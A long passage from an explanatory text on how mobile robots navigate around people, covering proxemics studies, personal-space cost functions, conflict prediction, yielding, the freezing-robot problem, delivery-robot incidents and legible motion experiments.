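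People also dislike a robot they can't see. In the 2021 study, Neggers and colleagues had robots pass people who were standing still. A humanoid scored 5.5 out of 7 for passing in front and 4.2 for passing behind, and a boxy industrial vehicle showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Some participants had heard the robot or felt the floor shake without knowing where it was going. In the later study, walkers found being overtaken less comfortable than meeting the robot head-on. These results agree, but they come from one laboratory. *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots* (Siebert, Klein and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate test in which 18 users generally preferred a following robot to stay back in Hall's social zone.

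The evidence on the effect of a robot's appearance is mixed. *SensHRPS* (2025) reports that people often give more space to taller or more human-like robots, but the meta-analysis found no consistent effect of appearance. The humanoid and the industrial vehicle also produced very similar comfort curves, except when passing behind. Krenn and colleagues cite work by Koay and colleagues in which people let a mechanical-looking robot come closer than a humanoid one until they got used to both.

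Posture had a clearer effect in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the one study that isolated it. When the humanoid held its arms straight out, 45 centimetres in front of its body, people stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away. This increase was smaller than the reach of the arms, so the hands ended up closer to the person than the torso had been. The distance needed to respect the preferences of 80% of participants rose to 1.47 metres. Gao and colleagues calculate that such a robot could stop there, lower its arms and then continue to 1.10 metres, though they didn't test this on people. For the bin robot, a load that sticks out in front should count as part of its body.

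In the reception study, the robot's apparent personality also seemed to affect how close people came. Visitors came within 0.61 metres of an "introvert" version on average, compared with 1.19 metres for an "extrovert" one. But the extrovert also spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch, so people may have been backing away from the noise. The result isn't a sound basis for a general rule until someone separates the effects of personality and noise.

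What people are doing with the robot probably matters more. Koay and colleagues found that people let a robot come closer when handing something over than when talking to it or just sharing a room with it. The receptionist's visitors fit this pattern, but they chose whether to interact, and the keener ones may have been bolder to begin with.

People usually want less distance from a robot as they become familiar with it. In a long-term study by Walters and colleagues, preferred distances shrank over the first one or two sessions and then held roughly steady. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, also found that preferred distances shrank with experience among 72 people whom a manufacturing robot approached in a corridor. Jafari and colleagues found no such adaptation in comfort ratings over five trials, but their robot was much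 faster. A distance setting that suits hospital visitors may therefore be wider than necessary for porters who are used to the robot.

Most of the evidence on how culture affects distance comes from encounters between people. *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot* notes that many studies have supported Hall's approach and also found significant cultural differences in spacing. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues' recordings span three continents, but the robots and their speeds differed from place to place, so the recordings can't isolate the effect of culture.

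People may accept a robot's position and still feel uneasy about it, as two studies of room size suggest. Gao and colleagues compared rooms 2.5 and 5 metres wide and found no detectable difference in where people stopped the robot, but 36 of the 41 participants said they felt more constrained by it in the narrower room. Leichtmann and colleagues also found no direct effect of room size on distance. They did find more arousal and less sense of control in small rooms, which were in turn associated with larger distances.

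### Personal space as a cost

A planner can use these measurements by charging the robot for coming close. Neggers and colleagues fitted their comfort ratings *C* with the curve

*C* = 1 + *a*(1 − exp(−*d*²/(2*σ*²)))

where *d* is the distance between centres, *a* sets how high comfort can rise, and *σ* sets how quickly it gets there. The exponential term is 1 at the person and falls towards zero with distance. Taken by itself, it is a personal-space cost, and engineers can also use such a term as a penalty in training.

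A circular cost treats all directions alike. Ginés Clavero, Martín Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation*, use an asymmetric version instead. For a person at the origin facing along the *x* axis, it is

*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*x*²/(2*σ*ₓ²) − *y*²/(2*σ*ᵧ²))

with one value of *σ*ₓ ahead of the person and another behind. The program enlarges the forward value as the person walks faster, so the cost reaches further along their path. It also closes the innermost 0.4 metres to the robot entirely. Stretching the cost forwards may seem to contradict the finding that people want more room behind them, but that finding concerned people standing still. Someone who is walking needs the space they are about to enter.

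Suppose the bin robot is crossing a hall and must pass to one side of a person standing there. Its planner minimises travel time plus *λ* times the personal-space cost, as in the social navigation formula given earlier. To keep the arithmetic short, let the planner count the cost once, at the closest point, with *σ* at 0.5 metres, close to the values Neggers and colleagues fitted for passing at the side. The cost is then exp(−2*d*²), and the robot has three paths to choose from.

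| Path | Closest distance | Time | Cost | Total, *λ* = 0.5 | Total, *λ* = 2 | Total, *λ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6 m | 10.0 s | 0.49 | 10.24 | 10.97 | 14.87 |
| Slight curve | 0.9 m | 10.2 s | 0.20 | 10.30 | 10.60 | 12.18 |
| Wide detour | 1.5 m | 11.0 s | 0.01 | 11.01 | 11.02 | 11.11 |

With *λ* at 0.5 the robot goes straight past, at 2 it takes the slight curve, and at 10 it makes the wide detour. It switches paths at weights of about 0.7 and 4.3. The comfort ratings suggest that a weight of 10 is wasteful here, since comfort in the corridor experiment had nearly levelled off by 0.9 metres, but they can't determine the right value of *λ*.

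### Where distance rules fail

A narrow corridor may not have room for the distance people prefer. Suppose a robot 65 centimetres wide meets a person 42 centimetres across the shoulders in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. Even if they press against opposite walls, their centres are only 97 centimetres apart as they pass. A planner that forbids the robot from entering Hall's personal zone, which extends to 1.2 metres, finds no way through and leaves the robot stuck. If the planner only penalises entering the zone, the robot can still pass, provided the safety layer permits it.

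Groups cause the opposite error. Two people talking 2.4 metres apart are each 1.2 metres from the midpoint between them. With the cost used above, their combined cost at that midpoint is only 0.11, less than the cost of passing one person at 0.9 metres, so the planner would send the robot between them. It needs a separate cost for the space the two share. Repiso, Garrell and Sanfeliu describe a similar case with one person in *Real-Life Experiment Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Collaborative Navigation Tasks*. When someone is reading a bulletin board, people avoid walking between the reader and the board, however much room there is.

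When a person has come to take a bin, a penalty that pushes the robot away from them is wrong. Repiso and colleagues note that if a robot stays too far away, people may not notice that it is interacting with them. Ginés Clavero and colleagues therefore remove the penalty from part of the personal zone, called the *cooperation zone*, so that the robot can stand there while it works with the person. In 100 simulated approaches, measured intrusion into personal space fell from 40% to 8%, even though the robot's average closest distance shrank from 0.68 to 0.57 metres. Part of the improvement probably comes from the new definition, since the robot was now standing in space that no longer carried a penalty, and no real person rated the result.

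The robot must also know when to open such a zone. *Socially Acceptable Behaviour for Robots Approaching Humans using an Adaptable Personal Space* (Jeppesen, Bodenhagen and Krüger, 2017) reshapes the personal space according to the position of the person's hands, so people can influence how the robot approaches. This would suit a porter reaching for a bin, but it wouldn't help with one whose hands are full.

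Passing very far from a person also has drawbacks. In Jafari and colleagues' hallway study, comfort was highest when the robot passed 0.75 to 1.0 metres to the side and lower when it passed farther away. That drop rests on few trials, and the overall link between side distance and comfort was not statistically significant, so it does not prove that people object to extra room. But a robot that swings across a hall to avoid one person loses time giving them space they may not want, and in a busy hall it gets in someone else's way.

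## Who gives way, and how

Comfort ratings show how much room a robot should leave as it passes someone. To leave that room, the robot has to start moving several seconds earlier, so it must predict from the person's current position and velocity how close the two will get.

### Detecting a conflict

The usual calculation assumes that both will hold a straight course at a steady speed. Let *r* be the person's position relative to the robot and *u* the person's velocity relative to the robot, each with a forward and a sideways part. After *t* seconds the person is at *r* + *ut*, and the squared distance between them is

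|*r*|² + 2*t*(*r* · *u*) + *t*²|*u*|²

This is smallest where its slope is zero, at the time

*t*₀ = −(*r* · *u*)/|*u*|²

The distance at that moment, |*r* + *ut*₀|, is the *minimal predicted distance*. If *t*₀ is negative, the two are already moving apart and there is no conflict.

Suppose the bin robot is driving down the corridor at 0.5 m/s. A person 6 metres ahead and 0.3 metres to its left is walking towards it at 1.2 m/s, parallel to the walls. Relative to the robot, the person approaches at 1.7 m/s and doesn't move sideways, so *r* is (6, 0.3), *u* is (−1.7, 0), and *t*₀ is 10.2/2.89, or 3.5 seconds. At that point their centres would be 0.3 metres apart. A robot 0.65 metres wide touches a person 0.42 metres across the shoulders when their centres are about 0.53 metres apart, so they will collide unless one of them moves.

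When two paths cross at right angles, a change of speed can prevent a collision or cause one. Suppose a person walking at 1.2 m/s is 3.6 metres from the crossing point, and a robot driving at 1.0 m/s is 3 metres from it. Both would arrive after three seconds. If the robot immediately slows to 0.5 m/s, the person goes first and the minimal predicted distance rises from zero to 1.4 metres. But if the robot is only 1.5 metres from the crossing point, it will clear the person by 1.15 metres if it keeps its speed, and slowing to 0.5 m/s would put the two on a collision course. The airport robot that stopped in front of four travellers made a similar mistake.

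### Who goes first

People judge these distances well. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016), seven volunteers walked through a gymnasium while a robot drove across their path at 1.4 m/s and never gave way. The researchers timed the robot's start so that it would reach the crossing point within 0.6 seconds of the walker. Walkers who were going to clear the robot by more than about a metre carried on, while the others adjusted their course or speed well before the crossing.

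In 139 of the 243 trials, the walker let the robot go first. In 70 of these, the walker had been on course to reach the crossing point ahead of the robot and dropped back. No walker who had been on course to pass second ended up going first. Walkers who gave up their lead adjusted more, changing the predicted distance by a median of 0.90 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for those who were already going to pass second. Between two people, the order is usually settled early. Vassallo and colleagues cite earlier work in which it could be predicted with 95% confidence from 2.5 metres before the crossing, before either walker had adjusted.

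Seven people are a small sample, and the researchers had told them only to expect a moving obstacle. The robot also looked heavy and metallic, which may be why the participants were so careful. Still, the result suggests a risk in designing a robot to yield whenever it can. If the robot and the person in the crossing example both halve their speed, they arrive after six seconds instead of three and still collide. Vassallo and colleagues themselves note that a cooperative robot might cancel out the walker's own avoidance.

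The robot can also use the minimal predicted distance to decide whether to give way. If the robot holds its course and this distance starts to grow, the person must be adjusting, and the robot can let them finish. If the person will reach the crossing point first, the robot should slow down early enough to widen their lead. If the robot will cross first with plenty of room, it should keep going. Whether the person should have priority even then depends on norms rather than geometry.

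### What each manoeuvre achieves in a corridor

Head-on meetings are harder to resolve than crossings because a change of speed doesn't alter how close the robot and the person will pass. The table applies the formula to the person 6 metres away, treating each change of speed as instant.

| What the robot does | Time until they are closest | Distance between centres |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 0.5 m/s | 3.5 s | 0.3 m |
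| Slows to 0.25 m/s | 4.1 s | 0.3 m |
| Stops | 5.0 s | 0.3 m |
| Backs away at 0.25 m/s | 6.3 s | 0.3 m |
| Continues while moving 0.5 m to the right | 3.5 s | 0.8 m |

Only the sideways move resolves the conflict. The others give the person more time but still leave them to walk round the robot. Moving right is better because the person is 0.3 metres to the robot's left. To pass at the same distance on the other side, the robot would have to move 1.1 metres left, crossing directly in front of the person.

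*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes a parcel robot built for the apartment blocks of Woven City, Toyota's test town near Mount Fuji. In a pilot study, ten people walked towards the robot while a hidden operator made it stop, drive along one side throughout, or start in the middle and move over. The team tested stopping and moving over at distances of 6, 8 and 10 metres. Participants generally rated stopping lowest. Some were uneasy when the robot kept to one side from the start, because they couldn't tell whether it might suddenly change position. They preferred to see it move over, but 6 metres felt uncomfortably close and some found the move confusing at 10, so the team chose 8 metres.

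In the main study, 42 employees walked along a mock corridor towards the robot, which now drove itself. They rated moving over at 8 metres 5.2 out of 7 for safety and 5.5 for smoothness, reliably higher than holding a steady course, slowing within 1.2 metres of the person or stopping at that distance. Moving over also scored 5.4 for politeness, reliably higher than holding a steady course or slowing, but not reliably higher than stopping. One participant disliked the robot stopping "because it also kind of stops me".

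This comparison overstates the benefit of moving over. The robot that moved over reacted much earlier than the others, and it also drove 20 centimetres nearer the wall, which left the person more room. The pilot tested stopping and moving over at equal distances, but with only ten people. At a blind corner, where nobody could react early, no behaviour was clearly better than the others.

Shiba and colleagues also cite a contrary result from an online survey by Tsui and colleagues, in which people who watched video clips of a robot passing someone rated stopping as the most polite and trustworthy behaviour. Stopping may have seemed considerate because the viewers didn't have to walk round the robot themselves.

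### Stepping aside in a tight space

In a narrow shop aisle, moving to one side may not be enough. To see how people manage, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020), in *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, first recorded 54 encounters between pairs of colleagues playing a shop clerk and a customer in a mock store. In 99 of the 108 individual performances, the person stepped aside, kept moving forward and turned their shoulders just before passing. The clerk usually turned first.

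The team then programmed a robot 54 centimetres wide to do the same in an aisle 95 centimetres wide. It moved aside when a customer came within 4 metres, and turned its body 60 degrees towards the customer when the two were 1.8 seconds from meeting. Each of 23 participants met four versions of the robot, which either turned or faced forward, and either kept moving or waited for the customer to pass. Participants found the robot warmer and more likeable when it turned, and slightly warmer but no more likeable when it kept moving.

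The robot was nearly round, so turning created almost no extra space. The effect of turning must have come from how people interpreted it. Some described the robot as kind or welcoming, others as watching them. While tuning the robot, the team also noticed that sideways wobbles of as little as 5 centimetres could make people feel pressured.

All four versions moved aside first, so the experiment doesn't show how much moving aside helped. It does suggest that a robot can stop without annoying people once it is out of their way. This is useful for the bin robot because its safety layer will probably halt it as the person comes alongside. In the Woven City pilot, people disliked the robot's stop, which left them to find their own way round.

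The two teams' starting distances, 8 metres and 4, are consistent because the robots differ in how quickly they can get out of the way. The Woven City robot moves sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the gap to the person shrinks by about 5 metres during its manoeuvre. If it starts when the person is 8 metres away, it finishes with a gap of about 3 metres. If it starts at 6 metres, the final gap is only about 1 metre. If the bin robot has the same sideways speed, it needs 2.5 seconds to move half a metre, and the gap shrinks by 4.3 metres in that time. To finish with a 3-metre gap, it would have to start when the person is just over 7 metres away. If the person is already at 6 metres, it should move at once.

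The robot and the person may still choose the same side. Senft and colleagues' robot never switched sides, so when customers picked its side and tried to make it switch, it stopped in front of them until they moved. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) describes a controller that keeps adjusting, slowing the robot and steering it away from the pedestrian as the projected time to collision falls. In one simulated encounter on a pavement 3.2 metres wide, the pedestrian drifted from the robot's right to its left, and the robot, which had started to the left, had to swerve back. Such adjustments can lead to the reciprocal dance. The best protection against both blocking and the dance is for the robot to show early which side it will take.

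### Backing off, and asking people to move

If a doorway is too narrow for two, a robot can't step aside. Waiting in front of it leaves people unsure what the robot will do, as happened with the airport robot. In *Back-off*, Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler therefore designed a short backward movement to signal that the person may go first. They compared it with three other motions in a video study with 167 people at a university and in public places, and viewers could best tell what the robot intended when it moved backward.

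The study measured how people interpreted a film, so it doesn't show whether they would walk through the door sooner. The movement may also need tuning for each robot. *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (Reinhardt and Bengler, 2021) argues from research on how people perceive distance and speed that the movement a person expects depends on the robot's size and where the person is standing. Backing up also means the robot has to drive the same stretch again. At a doorway this is usually worthwhile, since reversing half a metre can free the whole opening.

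A robot that can't get out of the way, or has no route unless someone moves, can ask the person to move. Shiba and colleagues cite an indoor study by Kamezaki and colleagues in which a robot with its path blocked used several kinds of signal to induce a person to move, and people reacted to it better than to the comparison robots. This supports asking over waiting silently, but it doesn't show that a robot should ask when it could move aside itself.

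People already make way for robots without being asked, and some resent it. MyJoyOnline quotes John Roberts, a Chicago resident who liked delivery robots until one approached during a family walk and his family had to dodge it on "the one strip reserved for walking". The bin robot should try moving aside and backing up before it asks anyone to move. It should also ask only for what the person can easily do. It could ask a porter leaning on a wall to step aside, but not one who is pushing a bed.

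### Why planners freeze

In a crowd, a robot may have no path that keeps it far enough from everyone's predicted positions. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called the result the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Trautman and Krause showed that the problem had little to do with the individual forecasts or their uncertainty, though uncertainty seems the obvious cause. Suppose the planner allows for a person drifting up to 20 centimetres to either side for every second it looks ahead. After 3.5 seconds, someone 42 centimetres wide could be anywhere in a strip 1.82 metres across, which is wider than a 1.5-metre corridor. Better forecasts would narrow the strip.

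Suppose a row of people is walking towards the robot across a hall, with a metre of space between neighbours. The robot is 65 centimetres wide and its planner requires 30 centimetres clear on each side, so it needs a gap of 1.25 metres. Even a perfect forecast of where these people would walk if the robot weren't there contains no such gap, so the robot freezes. The forecast leaves out how people would respond to the robot. Two neighbours who saw it coming could each shift by 13 centimetres and let it through.

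The remedy is the coupled prediction and planning described earlier. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, did this with a model called interacting Gaussian processes. In outline, it gives each combination of paths the probability

*P*(robot's path, people's paths) ∝ *P*(robot's path) × *P*(people's paths) × *ψ*

The first two factors describe how each would move alone. The factor *ψ* is close to 1 if the paths stay apart and close to 0 if they collide, so combinations in which everyone avoids everyone else become much more likely.

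Suppose the bin robot has moved to the wall and can pass only if the person shifts slightly. From the person's walking alone, the planner estimates a 20% chance that the person will shift. If it treats that forecast as fixed, it predicts an 80% chance of contact and stops the robot. A coupled planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by *ψ*, which might be 1 for a clean pass and 0.05 for contact. The weights become 0.2 and 0.04, so the estimated chance that the person shifts rises to 0.2/0.24, or 83%.

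The estimate now depends on *ψ*, an assumption about how reliably people avoid contact. For someone looking at a phone, 0.5 may be more realistic than 0.05, which lowers the estimate to 33%. A planner that uses one value for everybody will drive too boldly at people who aren't going to move. It should start by assuming that a person is only modestly reliable, and assume more when the person visibly begins to make room.

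Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the approach in 488 runs through real, dense crowds. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner, which did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. Accounting for cooperation therefore improved safety as well as speed, probably because a robot whose planner finds no good path tends to move abruptly.

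Shen and colleagues examined 138 works on planning around moving obstacles, most from the past decade, and still count freezing among the challenges specific to the field. Some newer planners address the growth of uncertainty directly. One by Chiang and colleagues tolerates more risk in the later parts of a path than in the next few steps. In the corridor, a robot using it could set off despite the 1.82-metre strip, because the strip lies 3.5 seconds ahead and will shrink as the person gets closer. This wouldn't help with the row of people in the hall, where the gap really is too narrow until somebody moves. It also wouldn't fix a different fault that looks the same, in which a trained policy has learned to stop because its rewards favour stopping.

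### When the stopped robot is the obstacle

A robot that freezes or waits can block someone's way, depending on where it stops. On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane road while a Starship Technologies delivery robot stood on the kerb ramp at the far side. In Ackerman's account, carried by NCDJ, the robot didn't move as the walk signal ran out, and the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She forced her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp. In a passage quoted by Girma (2020), she said that doing this causes "a painful jolt" and could have left her stuck halfway.

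The university paused its tests less than two hours after Ackerman described the incident online, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). A Starship spokesman apologised to the newspaper, said the robots are meant to wait behind the ramp, and blamed a mapping error at that intersection. Starship also told The Spoon, a news site, that its footage confirmed Ackerman "was able to access passage onto the sidewalk". The two replies are consistent with each other and with her account, since she reached the pavement, but not by the ramp.

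Two other wheelchair users, Heather Tomko and Alisa Grishman, said that robots had blocked them on Pittsburgh pavements that month. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots came back the same week under human supervision, with maps changed to leave more space at crossings. Axios reported in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* that the university declared the service operational the following January.

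Moving a robot's stopping place slightly can decide whether anyone can get past. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the bin robot leaves about 42 centimetres on each side if it stops in the middle and 85 centimetres on one side if it stops against the wall. A wheelchair 65 centimetres wide fits only through the larger gap. Planners therefore need to score waiting places as well as paths. The engineer can mark ramps, doorways and lift entrances as places the robot may cross but not wait in, and the planner can check that the far side is free before the robot enters one. Ackerman doubted that a street corner has any harmless place for a robot to wait. At corners where she is right, the robot has to wait further back, or its operator has to choose another route.

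Good maps don't determine who gives way on an open pavement. Girma was walking with a guide dog when a robot stopped about 30 centimetres from the dog. Girma waited for it to recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was, so each was waiting for the other. If a person doesn't move within a few seconds of a robot stopping, the robot should treat that as evidence that its stop has failed and try something else.

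A collision in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 shows how a robot's attempt to yield can put it in a person's way. Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter when a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path. When he accelerated to get round it, the robot stopped and he ran into it. According to the company's explanation in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and give them right of way "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The company said the robot then stopped because it sensed someone close by, and that it considers stopping the robot's fail-safe state.

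Serve didn't publish its data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the robot misjudged Chaney's course or kept reacting to his attempts to avoid it. The behaviour looks much like the reciprocal dance, ended by an abrupt stop. That stop would probably have been only a nuisance to a person on foot, but a scooter can't sidestep and needs distance to brake. A robot beside a scooter or wheelchair should therefore choose a side earlier and keep to it. If it has to stop, it should slow down gradually whenever the separation formula allows.

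Emergency crews also need space, and a robot may not recognise this. Within days of Chaney's collision, someone filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire engine that was responding to a call in Hollywood. In a case 1st Responder News described in March 2026, firefighters in effect gave way to a delivery robot that rolled into their scene. They stopped work and moved a ladder and a hose out of its way because it didn't treat their equipment as a barrier. The robot's logistics manager told them it would have recognised a traffic cone and stayed out.

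Several robots can block a space that one would leave open. At the end of August 2026, a group of Coco delivery robots clogged a Chicago pavement as they left their station for the day. The company blamed a "deployment error" that made them all reroute at once, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A diner in Miami saw two delivery robots stuck facing each other until one reversed, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*. Robots that all follow the same rule for yielding need some way to break ties, such as a fixed order of priority or a random delay.

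News reports like these can't show how common the problem is, because people don't film the robots that pass without trouble. In 2021, observers at Northern Arizona University spent five days on the campus and recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, along with 60 encounters of moderate risk. Policy Options reports that the robots were to blame in most cases. We can't calculate a rate without the total number of encounters, but these figures make it hard to blame the incidents in Pittsburgh and West Hollywood on a few faulty machines.

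## Making the robot's next move clear

People can avoid a robot more easily if they can tell early which way it will go. The robot can show this through the way it drives, or add a signal such as a light, a sound or a turn of the head. The way it drives matters more, because people draw conclusions from a robot's path even when its designers didn't consider how that path would look.

### Legible and predictable motion

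*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when they already know the robot's goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and correctly. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

Let *g* be a goal and *ξ* the robot's path so far. Predictable motion has a high *P*(*ξ* | *g*), the probability of the path given the goal. Legible motion has a high *P*(*g* | *ξ*), the probability of the goal given the path. Bayes' rule connects them:

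*P*(*g* | *ξ*) = *P*(*ξ* | *g*) *P*(*g*) / Σ *P*(*ξ* | *g*′) *P*(*g*′)

*P*(*g*) is how likely the observer thought goal *g* was before seeing the robot's path, and the sum runs over every goal *g*′ the robot might have. The observer can't identify the robot's goal from a path, even one they would expect, if a robot with a different goal would have taken the same path.

Suppose the bin robot is in the middle of the corridor and will pass an approaching person by keeping to its own left. The person thinks the robot is equally likely to pass on either side, and has a rough idea of how such robots begin to pass someone.

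| What the robot does first | How often, if it will keep left | How often, if it will keep right | Belief that it will keep left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight on | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Drifts left | 28% | 2% | 93% |
| Drifts right | 2% | 28% | 7% |

Driving straight on is the more predictable start, but it doesn't change the person's belief about which way the robot will go. The less common move, drifting left, raises their belief that it will go left to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.02), or 93%. If the person expects robots to keep right and gives the left only a 20% chance, the same drift raises that belief to 78%, so a robot that goes against local convention has to signal more strongly.

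A legible path should also show early where the robot is going. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual legibility score, which averages the observer's belief in the true goal over the whole movement and gives earlier moments more weight. For example, in a four-second approach with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a robot that drifts left at once scores 93%, while one that waits until the last second scores 54%, even though both end on the same side.

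People don't always watch closely enough to draw these conclusions. A common model of the observer allows for this with a number *λ*, unrelated to the weight on social cost earlier:

*P*(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*λ*))

Δ measures how much better the motion fits keeping left than keeping right, and *λ* rises as the person pays less attention. With Δ at 1, an attentive person with *λ* at 0.5 is 88% sure that the robot will keep left, while a distracted person with *λ* at 2 is only 62% sure. To bring the distracted person up to 88%, the robot would have to make Δ four times as large, for example by moving over sooner and further.

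Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a path could depart from what observers expect. People read the robot's goal better as the motion became more legible within that limit, but paths beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the goal. The same mathematics can also produce misleading motion. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes paths designed to head for a decoy before curving to the real goal. A bin robot that swings left round a parked trolley and then passes the person on the right accidentally misleads them in the same way.

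### Which intention to show

Dragan and colleagues' formula works for any set of goals, so a designer has to choose the set. Much of the early work on navigation used the robot's destination as the goal. This is nearly useless in a corridor, because driving straight to the far end is both the most legible and the most predictable way to get there. The person can already see the robot coming towards them and needs to know how it will get past.

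Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this at the University of Michigan. They used room dividers to build a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Playing factory inspectors, 45 people walked back and forth, putting coloured stickers on an easel at each end, while a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a slim wheeled robot, always drove in the opposite direction. Each trial had six crossings and lasted about 80 seconds. Every participant tried all five versions of the robot's controller, in a balanced order.

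The controllers all used the same planner. Twenty times a second, it compared 250 possible paths over the next three seconds and chose a motion that balanced progress, safety and, in four of the controllers, legibility.

- The *destination* controller made its end of the hallway obvious.
- The *fixed-side* controller showed which side it would take, but the researchers had picked that side at random before the trial.
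- The *adaptive-side* controller predicted which side the person would choose and signalled the other.
- *Social Momentum*, which Mavrogiannis had introduced with two other colleagues in 2018, also adapted to the person, but used a different measure of passing side.
- The plain controller had no legibility term.

Social Momentum uses angular momentum from physics. For two bodies, this is proportional to their relative speed multiplied by the smallest predicted distance between them, and its sign depends on which side they will pass. In the corridor example from the last section, the person was 0.3 metres to the robot's left and the gap was closing at 1.7 m/s, which gives 0.51. If the robot plans to pass half a metre further to the right, the figure rises to 1.36. If it starts to move left, the figure falls to zero before it can grow again with the opposite sign. A planner that favours larger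 figures therefore reinforces the passing side that is already emerging, which makes it less likely to begin a reciprocal dance.

Goyal and colleagues treated an encounter as settled once the minimal predicted distance between the robot and the person rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. They measured how early this happened by counting the seconds from then until the two were closest.

| Controller | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
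|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

At the participants' usual walking speed, the person and the robot still had about 2.3 metres left to close when Social Momentum resolved an encounter. With the destination controller, they had about 11 centimetres left, so they were almost side by side before they had room to pass comfortably.

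People also walked more smoothly when the robot showed which side it would pass on. Their average acceleration was reliably lower with all three passing-side controllers than with the plain or destination ones. The two adaptive controllers scored reliably higher for competence than the other three. Participants found the destination controller more mentally and physically demanding than either adaptive one, and complained that it ignored where they were.

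The controllers did not differ reliably in how much people's paths twisted, or in how rushed, successful or hard-working people felt. The fixed-side controller did no better than the plain one on any of the ratings, and adapting the side made no reliable difference to how smoothly people walked. People also gave similar answers under every controller when asked whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going. That question was about the destination, which was obvious throughout, so the similar answers are weak evidence of a failure of legibility. A question about the passing side would have been a better test.

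Goyal and colleagues added the settling-time analysis after seeing the ratings. They treat an early settling time as a sign that the person understood the robot early. But a robot that moves aside increases the predicted distance even if the person never looks up, and Social Momentum made the widest and earliest sideways moves. The benefit may come partly from the extra room, as in the Woven City experiment.

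Convention doesn't easily explain this result. Across all the controllers, 69% of encounters ended with the person and the robot on the same customary sides. The share was highest with the destination and plain controllers, at 81% and 76%, because they left the choice to the person. It was only 51% with the fixed-side controller, yet people settled those encounters much earlier. Clearly signaling an unusual side therefore worked better than giving no signal and letting people pass on the usual one.

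### How much of the avoiding the robot does

The robot's share of avoidance comes from a method by Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*. It starts by measuring the conflict at each moment as

*C* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*d*₀)

where *d* is the minimal predicted distance and *d*₀ is the distance between centres at which the two would just touch. *C* is 1 when they are heading straight for each other and 0 when they will miss.

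The program then calculates how large the conflict would be if the robot had kept its previous velocity while the person moved as they actually did. The difference between this and the actual conflict is the robot's contribution at that moment. The program does the same for the person, adds up each one's contributions, and divides the robot's total by the combined total to get the robot's share. Suppose *d*₀ is 1 metre and the two start on a head-on course. If the robot's turns add 0.2 metres to the predicted distance and the person's add 0.8, the conflict disappears and the robot's share is 20%.

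By this measure, the robot in the Michigan hallway always did less than a quarter of the avoiding, partly because at 0.33 m/s it couldn't move far sideways in the time available. Probst and colleagues simulated a robot and a pedestrian that used the same avoidance rule. The robot did 64% of the avoiding when it overtook at twice the pedestrian's speed, and half when the two met head-on at equal speeds.

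How early a robot adjusts to people also matters. Probst and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square among 20 pedestrians. When the robot reacted only to people within a metre, its median share of the avoidance was 3%, compared with 33% when it followed the same rule as the pedestrians and began to adjust earlier. A count of collisions would have made the first robot look safe, because the pedestrians did most of the avoiding.

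The right share for the robot depends on the situation, and a higher one isn't always better. When a robot overtakes someone from behind, it should do all the avoiding because the person can't see it. Its share should also be close to 100% when it meets a porter pushing a bed. Half seems fair between two equally mobile walkers, but Probst and colleagues haven't yet established what people expect of a robot. Their full method also gives more weight to conflict close to the moment of passing, so an agent that reacts early gets less credit than one that reacts late. This would count against a legible robot. Goyal and colleagues' formula doesn't include this weighting.

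### When people are distracted

In their second study, Goyal and colleagues used the same stickers and hallway with 45 new participants, who also listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone. Each participant encountered the robot running each of the two adaptive controllers and the plain one. The researchers reused the first study's results for comparison.

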